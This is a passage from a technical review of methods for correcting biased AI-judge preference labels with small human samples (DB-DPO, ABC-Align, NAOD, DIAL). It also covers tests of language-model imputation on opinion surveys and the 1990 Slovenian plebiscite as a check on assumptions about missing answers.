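Their guarantee assumes that both sets have the same distribution of prompts, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards, and that the human-labeled set covers every kind of response in the AI-labeled set. Bounded rewards exclude the problem mentioned earlier, in which a flexible network lowers the corrected loss without limit. Under these assumptions, the trained model's average reward falls short of the best achievable by an amount on the order of

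$$\left(\frac{v}{m}\right)^{1/4} + \left(\frac{v\,\nu}{n}\right)^{1/4} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\lVert \hat w - w\rVert,$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the models under consideration, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and the last factor is the error in the estimated weights. Halving the disagreement helps the second term as much as doubling the human sample. But $\nu$ includes ordinary disagreement between people, so it can be large even for a judge with exactly the right probabilities.

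### What the DB-DPO experiments compared

Xia and colleagues tested the method on completing film reviews with positive sentiment, summarizing Reddit posts, and single-turn dialogue. They deliberately biased each judge. One favored the first response listed when two sentiment scores were close, one favored longer summaries, and one favored responses it was likely to write itself. The judges agreed with the target labels on 63% to 67% of comparisons.

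The target labels also came from models. A "gold" reward model supplied them for sentiment, and Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for human annotators in the other two tasks. In the main tests, 20% of comparisons had a target label. A second grader, GPT-6 Luna, played no part in training. The win rates are against the starting model for sentiment and against responses from the original datasets for the other tasks:

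| Task and grader | DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO on target labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, gold reward model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

In every case, the correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between mixed labels and target labels. The dialogue results are the least certain, with margins of error of up to 1.9 points. These margins account only for the choice of test prompts. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so another training run could give a different result.

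For summaries, Xia and colleagues also varied the share of target labels from 5% to 30%. DB-DPO beat mixed labels at every share under both graders. With target labels on 10% of comparisons, it won 73.4% of the time under Claude Haiku 5.5, slightly more than the 72.5% that mixed labels achieved with 30%. The weights for different response sources added only about half a point.

These results show that correcting AI labels is better than mixing them with target labels, but not that the AI labels helped, because the main comparisons include no model trained on the target labels alone. Judges this poor give reason to doubt that they did. When a judge disagrees with people 37% of the time, the difference between the two labels has a variance of up to 0.37, while a human label has a variance of at most 0.25. When estimating a simple proportion, a correction at full weight could then be noisier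 than ignoring the judge. PPI++ would reduce the weight, but DB-DPO has no such adjustment.

### A companion method without reward scores

Debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), from the same paper, does not assume that each response has a single score. It trains the language model to maximize the probability that people prefer its responses to the starting model's, with the usual penalty for drifting from that model. At each step, the language model writes new responses and the judge compares them with the starting model's. DIPO then subtracts the judge's average error on the human sample, giving more weight to responses that the current model is likely to write. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) had developed a similar correction in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, for preference data without a separate AI-labeled set. Their estimate approaches the right answer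 if either the preference model or the model of how the responses were generated is correct.

DIPO's results were less consistent. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the judge, it raised the win rate for summaries from 65.6% to 69.8%, but with GPT-6 Luna the rate fell from 67.7% to 67.0%. When 30% of comparisons had target labels, the uncorrected method was 5 points ahead under GPT-6 Luna. DIPO+, which adds a term for the target labels, did much better, with win rates of 75.8% under Claude Haiku 5.5 and 72.2% under GPT-6 Luna. Part of that gain may not come from the labels, because the extra term also halves the effective penalty for drifting from the starting model, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge.

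DIPO is also somewhat biased in practice, because Xia and colleagues did not use the exact weights from the theory in their experiments. They limited the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, which reduces noise. A wider range, closer to the theory, lowered the win rate under both graders.

### Accepting some bias on purpose

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, make this exchange deliberately. Training moves a model's parameters along the gradient of the loss, and they combine three estimates of that gradient. Let $g_H$ be the gradient from the human labels, $g_J$ the gradient from the judge's labels on the same comparisons, and $G_J$ the gradient from its labels on the rest. The combined gradient is

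$$\hat g = g_J + a\,(g_H - g_J) + b\,(G_J - g_J).$$

The weight $a$ determines how much of the judge's bias the human labels remove. With $a=1$, they remove all of it on average. The weight $b$ affects only the noise, because the two gradients it multiplies have the same average. With $a=0$ and $b=1$, training uses only the AI labels outside the human sample. DB-DPO uses $a=b=1$, apart from the weights for different response sources.

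If $a$ is fixed at 1, the squared error of the gradient can't fall below $S/n$, however many AI labels the developer adds. Here $n$ is the number of human labels, and $S$ is the part of the variance in their gradients that the judge's gradients don't explain. Lowering $a$ reduces this noise but leaves a bias of $(1-a)B$, where $B$ is the size of the judge's average gradient error. With unlimited AI labels, the total error is smallest at

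$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}.$$

Suppose $B^2 = 0.04$ and $S = 4$. With 100 human labels, $S/n$ is also 0.04, so the correction gets a weight of one half. With 1,000 labels, $S/n$ is 0.004 and the weight rises to 0.91:

| Human labels | Best weight $a$ | Squared error with full correction | Squared error with best weight | Squared error with AI labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
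| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.0040 | 0.0036 | 0.040 |

Accepting some bias halves the error in the first case and reduces it by only 9% in the second. As the human sample grows, the two approaches become the same.

A developer doesn't know $B$ or $S$ and has to estimate them during training. One way is to split the human labels in a batch in half, calculate the difference between the human and AI gradients in each half, and multiply the two differences. Their noise is independent, so the product averages to $B^2$. Frankel and colleagues use this method for reinforcement learning. For reward models and DPO, they adjust both weights after every step according to an estimate of the total error.

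In this calculation, $n$ is the number of human labels in one training batch. Some of the noise from sampling batches averages out over many steps, but the judge's bias can keep shifting the updates in the same direction. The best weight for one step may therefore leave too much bias over a whole training run. Frankel and colleagues' bound keeps a term for this bias, and they describe a variant that removes the bias over time.

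### How ABC-Align performed

The main baseline in the tests is PP-SSL, an earlier method that keeps the correction unbiased and tunes only how heavily to use the AI labels. One of the other two baselines trains on the human labels alone, and the other pools human and AI labels without correction.

In the reward-model test, Frankel and colleagues trained only the final layer of Llama 3.2 3B on Skywork's collection of 80,000 preferences. They kept the original labels, which they treat as human, for 1%, 5% or 10% of the comparisons, and simulated AI labels for the rest by flipping a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the originals. ABC-Align was the most accurate method in all nine settings. With 1% human labels and 20% flips, it correctly predicted 77% of held-out choices, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% when training used only the human labels.

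Random flips are a lenient test of a method that tolerates bias, since the shrinkage they cause in reward gaps does not show up in accuracy. A second test avoided this by taking AI labels from other reward models, whose errors depended on features such as length and formatting. Human labels covered 5% of comparisons:

| Source of AI labels | Agreement with human labels | Human labels alone | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
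|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align performed best throughout. In the last row, labels from an untrained scoring layer improved the result by 5 points, even though the layer had learned nothing about preferences. Part of the gain may come from damping noisy updates, which would help a reward model with few human labels regardless of where the other labels came from.

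Another check suggests that much of the advantage over PP-SSL comes from tuning. With 5% human labels and 10% flips, ABC-Align reached about 68% accuracy and PP-SSL about 64%. But PP-SSL reached about 67% when its weight was fixed at the best value the researchers had tried. The best fixed mixture that allowed bias reached 69%. Allowing bias therefore added perhaps 2 points here, and the rest of the difference arose because PP-SSL did not select its best weight. All accuracies in this check were lower than in the main test, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

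In the DPO test, they trained all the parameters of Llama 3.2 3B on about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, again with 10% of the remaining labels flipped:

| Original labels kept | Those labels alone | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| 10% | 66% | 68% | 71% | not given as a number |
| 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

The figures are the share of held-out comparisons in which the trained model's implied reward favored the recorded winner. Nobody graded the answers the model wrote. ABC-Align with 5% of the labels did better than training on 30% of them without AI labels.

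The third test used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that favors answers scoring above the average of several answers to the same prompt. Llama 3.2 3B wrote eight answers to each grade-school mathematics problem. A program checked the answers to 5%, 10% or 30% of the problems, and a less reliable reward model scored the rest. The model trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of new problems when the program checked 5% and 75.2% when it checked 30%, about 1.5 to 2 points more than with PP-SSL. The test used no human preferences, so the result supports the method for combining reliable and unreliable scores more than it supports imputing human judgments.

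### Deciding what people should label

A developer can also get more from a small budget by choosing what to pay for. Dong and colleagues consider two purchases. A person can supply the true answer, or for less money say which of two AI guesses is closer to it. Suppose a true answer costs $\rho$ times as much as a comparison. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be the information available with the true answer, with the comparison, and with the AI guesses alone. If the developer picks items at random, comparisons belong in the best mix whenever

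$$\rho > \frac{e_1 - e_3}{e_2 - e_3}.$$

If a true answer adds five times as much information as a comparison, comparisons are worth buying once a true answer costs more than five times as much. A refined version of the method uses the data already available to set each item's probabilities of buying a true answer or a comparison so that the final variance is as small as possible.

They tested this by estimating how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe" in online requests. Five people had rated the requests for politeness, and GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.1 provided guesses. Buying a mix of true ratings and comparisons gave shorter confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true ratings, and coverage stayed close to the intended 90%. The researchers derived the comparisons from the human ratings instead of asking people for them. The method assumes that comparisons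 never contradict the ratings, but real ones could.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, ask which comparisons to send to the judge when a separate human sample is available. They model the judge's log-odds as the human reward gap plus a bias that depends on features such as length. If the better answer in every selected pair is also the longer one, researchers can't tell from the judge's choices whether it responded to quality or length. With one reward feature, one bias feature and a correlation of $r$ between them across the selected pairs, the AI labels contain only a fraction $1-r^2$ of the information about human preferences that they appear to contain. At a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 AI labels provide as much of this information as 190 would with no correlation.

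Selection can also reintroduce errors that previously canceled out, such as those of the earlier judge that misjudged length in opposite directions in stories and technical answers. Du and colleagues' nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD) therefore selects comparisons that separate the judge's bias from human preferences, prioritizing those that matter most for the resulting policy.

They tested it on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, with archived choices from 17 AI judges. They used 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 AI labels. Regret measures how far the resulting policy is from one based on a separate set of human votes:

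| How the judge's comparisons were chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on new human votes |
|---|---|---|
| No AI labels | 18.25 | 56.8% |
| Least certain comparisons | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Most informative, ignoring the judge's bias | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.3% |

NAOD had 29% lower regret than the matching design that ignored bias, and its regret was lower in 14 of 15 random splits of the data. Accuracy on new votes hardly changed. The common rule of sending the judge the least certain comparisons did much worse than choosing comparisons at random, which may be the clearest practical lesson.

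The budgets also exclude the human labels used to learn the judges' biases. Du and colleagues learned these biases from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI labels, many times the largest human budget in the test. In simulations with fewer earlier comparisons than new AI labels, errors in the learned bias made NAOD worse than the design that ignored the bias. The two were about equal when the numbers matched, and NAOD was better once there were twice as many earlier comparisons as new AI labels.

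*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of human labels needed to rank items such as competing models. It first estimates how strongly each judge favors the answer shown first, which is more exact than averaging over the two orders. In the earlier example, a judge added 1 to the log-odds of the answer shown first, and averaging shrank a reward gap of 1 to 0.80. A model with a separate position effect would recover the full gap. *DIAL* then finds the ranking that the judges share and the main ways the judges differ, and uses the human labels only to decide how to combine these few patterns.

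With $N$ items and $n$ human comparisons, estimating every item's score from human labels alone has an expected excess loss of about $(N-1)/2n$. If people's preferences are a combination of $d$ patterns, the loss falls to $d/2n$. If they are not, the judges' patterns add a fixed error $\Delta$, and using them pays only while

$$n\,\Delta < \frac{N-1-d}{2}.$$

For 50 items, three patterns and an error of 0.02, combining AI and human labels does better than using human labels alone up to 1,150 human comparisons. Beyond that, the human labels do better alone, so DIAL includes an adjustable weight between the two sources. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 choices from 21 judges for three benchmarks of human preferences. They report strong agreement with human rankings from limited labels, even where the human labels alone were too sparse to give finite scores.

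### Less error or honest intervals

DIAL and ABC-Align both rely on AI labels when human labels are scarce, and rely on them less as the human sample grows. DB-DPO removes the bias on average at any sample size. Which method is better depends on what the developer wants from the result.

For a single trained model, it is sensible to minimize total error, because a noisy estimate of how much people value length becomes a fixed error in the reward, and optimization exploits that error just as it exploits a judge's bias. In the worked example with 100 human labels, halving the error is worthwhile.

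The same rule can produce confidence intervals that contain the true value less often than they should. For a single weight in the reward, with 100 human labels, the remaining bias and the standard error are both 0.1, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value 83% of the time. With a better judge, whose bias is half as large, the total error is even smaller, but the rule relies on the judge more and coverage falls to 48%. With the original judge and 1,000 human labels, coverage is 94%. An unbiased correction is therefore better for estimating what people value and how certain that estimate is.

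The rule also relies most on the judge when the evidence about the judge is weakest. For a single weight, $a$ falls below one half when the judge's bias is smaller than $\sqrt{S/n}$, the noise left in the fully corrected estimate. A developer can barely detect such a bias with a human sample of size $n$, and so can't count on the full gain in the table. Frankel and colleagues did not test ABC-Align against DB-DPO, and Xia and colleagues did not test a version that accepts bias by design, so the experiments don't show which approach is better.

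### Whose judgments the experiments used

None of the experiments that trained a language model with these corrections used labels collected from people for the purpose, and most used labels known to come from models or programs:

| Experiment | Source of the "human" labels | Source of the AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, sentiment | A reward model | An altered sentiment classifier |
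| Xia and colleagues, summaries and dialogue | Claude Haiku 5.5 | An altered Qwen3 1.7B |
| Frankel and colleagues, reward model | The dataset's own labels | Random flips, or other reward models |
| Frankel and colleagues, DPO | UltraFeedback, itself AI feedback | Random flips |
| Frankel and colleagues, GRPO | A program that checks answers | A reward model |
| Dong and colleagues, politeness | Ratings from five people | Two language models |
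| Du and colleagues | Votes on Chatbot Arena | 17 AI judges |
| Cai and colleagues | Three human-preference benchmarks | 21 AI judges |

The last three experiments used human judgments, but they estimated a relationship, a small reward model and rankings, respectively. Target labels from Claude Haiku 5.5 are also easier to imitate than labels from many human annotators, because one model's choices vary less.

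None of the experiments tested a case where a person's preference itself affected whether they gave a label. The human labels covered random subsets, existing datasets or comparisons selected using recorded data. An adaptive weight could do harm when feedback is voluntary. In the example of the blunt and flattering answers, the judge was right about the users who stayed silent but looked biased when checked against those who responded. ABC-Align would treat that difference as the judge's bias and, as more volunteers responded, shift weight from the accurate AI labels to the misleading human ones.

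## Tests of AI imputation on opinion surveys

Researchers can use opinion surveys to run a test that the training experiments did not include. They take questions that people have already answered, delete some of the answers under a chosen rule, fill the gaps with a language model, and compare the results with what people actually said. The rule can depend on the deleted answers themselves, so the test can include the informative missingness that makes voluntary feedback hard to use.

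### Hiding answers that people gave

In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues ran this test with more than 5 million imputed answers. Their main comparison used 140 opinion questions from 14 surveys of the Pew Research Center's panel of US adults. For each question, they drew 500 respondents and deleted half of the answers. Under MCAR, they deleted answers at random. Under MAR, the chance of deletion depended on the respondent's political ideology, which stayed in the data. Under MNAR, it depended on the answer itself.

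Most of the imputation methods filled the gaps five times. The researchers then ran a regression of ideology on the answer in each completed dataset and pooled the coefficients with Rubin's rules to get an interval. Coverage is the share of these intervals, across questions, that contained the coefficient for everyone who had answered the question, a group typically about five times as large as the sample.

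The language models saw each respondent's background, including age, religion, income and ideology. They received either no examples or the complete records of the 10 or 100 most similar respondents. They then stated a probability for each possible answer, and the researchers drew the imputed answers from those probabilities. This was the best of 84 designs that they had tried on a separate survey. They compared six open-weight models with statistical methods that included standard multiple imputation (the mice software with predictive mean matching) and TabPFN, a model pretrained on tables of data. These are the results for two of the language models and the main alternatives, against a target of 95%:

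| Method | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Incomplete rows dropped | 96% | 91% | 89% |
| Standard multiple imputation | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| TabPFN | 94% | 89% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 76% | 65% | 78% |
| Qwen3-30B, 100 examples | 84% | 78% | 85% |
| Qwen3-30B, no examples | 64% | 60% | 68% |

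Without examples, the other four models mostly did worse than these two, and one had coverage below 40% under MAR. Examples helped all six. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples, was typically about as close to the right coefficient as standard multiple imputation, but its intervals were 16% to 27% narrower and contained it less often. This difference in coverage was statistically significant only under MAR. Imputing one question took the language model about 15 minutes on specialized chips, while the statistical methods took a few seconds, mostly on a laptop.

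No method reached 95% under MNAR, and dropping the incomplete rows worked about as well as any of them. Dropping rows can do well here because the deleted answer was the predictor in the regression, and a linear regression on the complete rows stays unbiased when missingness depends only on the predictor.

The language models' coverage also depended on the subject. Standard multiple imputation stayed at or above 86% on all 14 surveys, but gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples fell to 76% and Qwen3-30B to 50%. The lowest figures came from surveys on race in America and on gender and leadership. On two German election surveys, gpt-oss-120b reached 78%, compared with at least 96% for standard multiple imputation.

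One possible explanation is that models do better on surveys they saw in training, but the evidence is mixed. Both language models did poorly on two later US surveys about politics, one of which was published after both models. Yet gpt-oss-120b did about as well as the statistical methods on a US health survey newer than its training data. Holtdirk and colleagues could not separate the effect of a survey's date from that of its topic.

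All six models are much less capable than the best current ones. The researchers chose models that survey organizations could run on their own machines, to keep respondents' data private. A stronger model might make smaller errors, but the results give no reason to assume they would be equally small on every subject.

### Why the intervals missed

Intervals can miss too often because they are too narrow or because they are in the wrong place. One sample isn't enough to tell which is the cause, so the researchers used Qwen3-30B to repeat the procedure 100 times for each of two questions. One question came from a group on which the model had done badly, and the other from a group on which it had done well.

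The difficult question was how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top executive position. With answers missing completely at random and 100 examples, the results were:

| | Standard multiple imputation | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the coefficient | −0.006 | −0.141 |
| Standard deviation of the coefficient across repetitions | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average width of the interval | 0.234 | 0.198 |
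| Coverage | 93% | 19% |

A 95% interval should be about 3.9 standard deviations wide, or 0.20 for a standard deviation of 0.05. The language model's intervals were about that wide, so they correctly reflected how much its estimates varied. But they were centered 0.141 too low and extended only 0.099 to either side. A normal distribution with this error and spread gives coverage of about 20%, almost exactly what was observed. If the intervals had been as wide as those from standard multiple imputation, coverage would have risen only to about 32%.

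Much of the error seems to have come from the language model itself. When the researchers skipped the model and copied the most common answer among the ten most similar respondents, the average error was only −0.018. The examples were roughly right on average, but the model's answers moved away from them.

On the easier question, about how often people come across altered videos or images, the model's coverage was 96%. Its coefficient was still 0.047 too low on average, but most intervals contained the true value because they extended 0.103 to either side and the estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.03. When missingness varied with ideology, coverage ranged from 60% to 99%, depending on which end of the political scale had more missing answers.

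This explanation may not generalize, because it rests on only two questions, which the researchers chose for being extreme. But the calculation shows that drawing the parameters of the imputation model, as proper imputation requires, would not have been enough, because it would have widened the intervals without moving them.

### Why accuracy picks the wrong imputer

People who use language models to simulate survey respondents usually judge the models by accuracy, or by how closely the simulated share of each answer matches the real share. Neither measure shows whether a model preserves the relationship an analyst wants to study.

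Suppose a population has equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and 70% of liberals but only 30% of conservatives support a policy. Half of the answers are missing at random, and three imputers fill the gaps:

| How the imputer fills a gap | Accuracy | Imputed share in favor | Gap between groups in the completed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier answer | 70% | 50% | 70 points |
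| A coin toss | 50% | 50% | 20 points |
| A draw at the group's true rate | 58% | 50% | 40 points (correct) |

All three imputers get the overall share exactly right. The one that most exaggerates the gap between the groups has the highest accuracy, and the correct one comes second.

The same effect occurred in practice with TabPFN. Drawing answers from its predicted probabilities gave 89% coverage under MAR. Always taking its most likely answer, which is equivalent to using hard labels, reduced coverage to 33%.

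Holtdirk and colleagues then ranked ten imputation methods by common prediction measures and by the error in the regression coefficient. If the two rankings agreed perfectly, the correlation between them would be 1:

| Prediction measure | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.09 | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| Macro-F1, which gives rare and common answers equal weight | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Match between imputed and true shares | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

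Each correlation is uncertain because it is based on only ten methods, but all three are near zero or negative under MNAR. A decision-tree version of mice had the best macro-F1 under MCAR and MAR and nearly the best under MNAR, but its coverage was only 73% to 85%.

The match between shares also fails when answers are missing not at random (MNAR), because the recorded answers are a distorted sample and any method that learns from them repeats the error. A language model given no examples doesn't use those answers, so its shares can come closest to the truth, but it can still assign support to the wrong people while getting the number of supporters right. These models had the best match under MNAR, but their coverage was among the lowest.

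In rankings of the 84 designs, prediction accuracy was a reasonable guide to imputation quality for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, but not for Qwen3-30B. An analyst would not have known in advance which case applied.

### A more favorable verdict from prediction

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about a different kind of model. They used data from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. The data covered 68,846 respondents and 3,699 questions, each reduced to two possible answers. An unmodified language model, Alpaca-7B, converted the text of each question into numbers. Kim and Lee then trained a small network that learned a set of numbers for each respondent and each survey year, and combined these with the question's numbers to predict the chance that the person would agree.

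They scored predictions by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who agreed receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen person who disagreed, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also checked how often the predicted share of people who agreed came within 5 percentage points of the real share:

| What was missing | AUC | Shares within 5 points |
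|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers | 0.868 | 92% |
| A whole year of answers to a question | 0.862 | 74% |
| Every answer to a question | 0.701 | 17.5% |

Their model had a higher AUC than standard multiple imputation whether responses were missing completely at random, at random, or not at random. It predicted the results of other organizations' polls almost as well in years when the General Social Survey had not asked the same question as in years when it had.

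These results do not contradict the coverage figures, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose one model gives supporters a 51% probability of support and opponents 49%, and another gives them 99% and 1%. Both have a perfect AUC, but answers drawn from the first model would be little better than coin tosses. Holtdirk and colleagues object that Kim and Lee did not test whether the imputations reflect uncertainty. Kim and Lee's network also learned from people's answers to many other questions, whereas the language models in the coverage test were given mainly demographic traits. A network like Kim and Lee's might have good coverage, but neither study measured it.

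The last row of the table resembles an AI judge labeling a topic such as grief when people have labeled only other topics. Kim and Lee's model could use the wording of the question and everything it had learned about each respondent, yet its estimate of the share of people who agreed was usually off by more than 10 points. Even this was a favorable case, since the hidden questions resembled others in the survey.

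### Too little variation

Kim and Lee cite several earlier comparisons in which language models answering as survey respondents gave a much narrower range of answers than real people, particularly within demographic groups. A model prompted to answer as a middle-aged conservative woman tends to give the typical answer for that group, although real members of the group disagree with one another.

Like the best guesses in van Buuren's simulation, such answers make people look more predictable than they are. If the standard deviation of simulated answers is half the real one, a researcher who used them to choose a survey's sample size would recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

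Training on survey answers reduced but did not remove this problem. Kim and Lee's model reproduced differences between groups well, especially between political camps, but still understated the variation within most groups. It was also less accurate for racial minorities and for people with less education or income, and more accurate for strong partisans than for independents. A matrix method that did not use the questions' text had similar gaps in accuracy, so Kim and Lee attribute the gaps mainly to how strongly a group's opinions are correlated, rather than to the language model's pretraining text.

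If preference labels follow a similar pattern, imputation would work best for people whose tastes are already easy to predict. The average agreement rate would not show this, because people with less predictable tastes are spread across every topic.

### Adding real answers

If the main problem is bias, a small sample of real answers should help more than further simulated ones. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this on a question about diet and two about economics and politics. They produced simulated answers in four ways, two by prompting and two by further training, and corrected the averages with 100 human answers using prediction-powered inference. The ranges below cover the four methods, averaged over the three questions:

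| Estimate | Error in the average answer | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers alone | 35% to 86% | Not reported, since intervals were invalid |
| Corrected, simulated answers at full weight | 7% to 19% | −32% to −43% |
| Corrected, weight chosen from the data | 3% to 5% | +1% to +7% |

The effective sample size is the number of human answers that would give the same precision without any simulated ones. At full weight, the simulated answers made the result less precise than the 100 human answers alone. With a weight chosen from the data, the effective sample size rose by at most 14% on any question, from 100 to about 114.

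Most of the fall in error probably came from asking 100 people. The chosen weights averaged 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the corrected estimate was close to the plain average of the human answers. The gain in effective sample size better measures the language model's contribution, and it was small.

Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers about diet between training the model and correcting its estimates. The error was lowest when they used 200 for training and 800 for correction. A developer who used every available human preference label to train the judge would have none left to measure the judge's bias.

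A single correction did not reduce the error for every group here either. In a test on diet, shifting every simulated answer to match the corrected average lowered the error in six of seven groups but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

Newer evidence also points to modest gains. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, combined survey answers on 83 outcomes with predictions for a much larger sample of Americans whose traits were known from census data. With that many predictions, a model that explains 10% of the variation in answers improves precision as much as collecting about 11% more human answers. For estimates of averages, conventional models trained on survey data provided the equivalent of 7% to 12% more answers, and language models provided less. Gains were generally smaller for regression coefficients, which is discouraging for reward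 models because the weights in a reward are coefficients. Wei and Zhu advise choosing a predictor to suit the quantity being estimated rather than for its accuracy on individual answers.

### From respondents to comparisons

These survey models predicted opinions mostly from a person's traits, whereas an AI judge reads the two responses that the person would have compared. Much of what makes one response better is in the text, so a judge's labels may predict human labels better than demographic traits predict opinions, and correcting the judge's labels could bring a larger gain.

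In other respects, preferences are harder to impute than survey answers. Survey researchers know a good deal about each respondent and have hundreds or thousands of answers to the same question. The best design in the coverage test relied on this by showing the model how similar people had answered that question. A preference dataset often has one label per comparison and little information about the annotator, so the closest available examples would be different people's choices between different responses.

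The complete rows performed well under MNAR in the survey test, where the missing answer was a predictor. That result does not carry over to preference data either, because the missing judgment is the outcome the reward model has to predict. In the example of the blunt and flattering answers, the complete rows gave the wrong reward gap.

The survey test also checked only one coefficient, within the population that supplied the data. A reward model has many weights, and a developer uses it to score new responses to new prompts, including responses that training has made very different from the original data. An interval can cover the weight on length in the original comparisons and still provide little evidence of how people would judge answers three times as long.

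The variation by subject probably carries over to preference labels, since an AI judge may be nearly unbiased on recipes and badly biased on grief. A developer must then choose between one biased correction for all topics and separate corrections based on few human labels each. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) proposes a compromise. The method uses the other topics to learn a curve that converts AI scores into expected human ratings, then corrects the converted scores with human labels from the topic in question. The confidence intervals remain valid even if the curve fits that topic badly.

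They prove that in large samples this improves on PPI++ only if the relationship is curved, because the weight in PPI++ already allows for any straight-line conversion. A hard preference label has only two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points, so converting hard labels gains nothing. To get the improvement, the developer has to keep the judge's probabilities.

A developer could also run the survey test on preferences, using a dataset in which people labeled every comparison. The developer would delete half of the labels, for instance more often where the person chose the blunter answer, and fill the gaps with AI labels. The developer could then fit the final layer of a reward model to each completed dataset and count how often the pooled intervals contain the reward gaps learned from all the human labels. Repeating this for each topic would show where the AI labels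 are safe to use, at least for comparisons like those in the dataset.

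## Behavioral studies of whether there is a judgment to recover

Imputation assumes that each missing answer has a definite value, the one a person would have given if asked. Researchers who delete survey answers and try to restore them know that someone gave each answer, but no person has judged most of the comparisons that an AI judge labels. Evidence from surveys and experiments suggests that the assumption holds for some questions but not others.

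### A vote that settled the missing answers

Slovenia's plebiscite of December 1990 gave researchers a rare chance to check assumptions about missing answers. The survey in the preceding month asked people about independence, secession from Yugoslavia, and whether they planned to vote. Rubin, Stern and Vehovar (1995) treated each "don't know" as a missing answer. The plebiscite's rules justified this because every eligible voter, including those who stayed home, would count as either a "yes" or a "no".

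According to GOV.SI's *30 years ago, Slovenians decided on an independent country at the plebiscite* (2020), 93.2% of eligible voters took part and 95% of those voted for independence, which gives the actual "yes" share of 88.5%. Verbeke and colleagues list the estimate under each assumption:

| Assumption about the missing answers | Estimated "yes" share | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None, since the analyst drops incomplete rows | 92.8% | +4.3 |
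| Missing at random, using two questions | 89.2% | +0.7 |
| Missing at random, using all three questions | 88.3% | −0.2 |
| Informative, in the 1995 analysis | 78.2% | −10.3 |
| Silence on each question depends on the answer to the other | 86.7% | −1.8 |
| Silence on both depends on the view of independence | 81.9% | −6.6 |
| Silence on both depends on the plan to vote | 76.4% | −12.1 |
| Silence on each question depends on the answer to that question | 74.1% | −14.4 |

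The last four models use only the questions on independence and voting. They fit the recorded answers equally well, so only the vote could show which came closest. The least accurate of them makes an assumption that an analyst might choose if they suspected people of hiding their views. Dropping incomplete rows gave an impossible figure, above the upper bound of 90.5%, because it discards people who do not plan to vote but left other questions blank, and these people still count as "no".

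Sadinle and Reiter (2016), in *Itemwise conditionally independent nonresponse modeling for incomplete multivariate data*, point out that support for independence rose during the survey month, which weakens this check. An accurate estimate of opinion that month should have been too low for the vote, so the close match under missingness at random may be partly luck. The same assumption can also be much harder to defend in other settings. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes it as not credible for recent US election polls, which commonly have response rates below 2%.

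The Slovenian plebiscite produced a value even for people who had no opinion when the interviewer called, because the rules counted both voting and staying home as answers. Nothing comparable happens to someone who can't decide which of two condolence notes is better. If a developer asks again a week later, the person makes a new judgment, which may differ from the one they would have made the first time. Even in Slovenia, the result could confirm only the overall share, not the votes an analyst had assigned to particular respondents.

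### Answers with no opinion behind them

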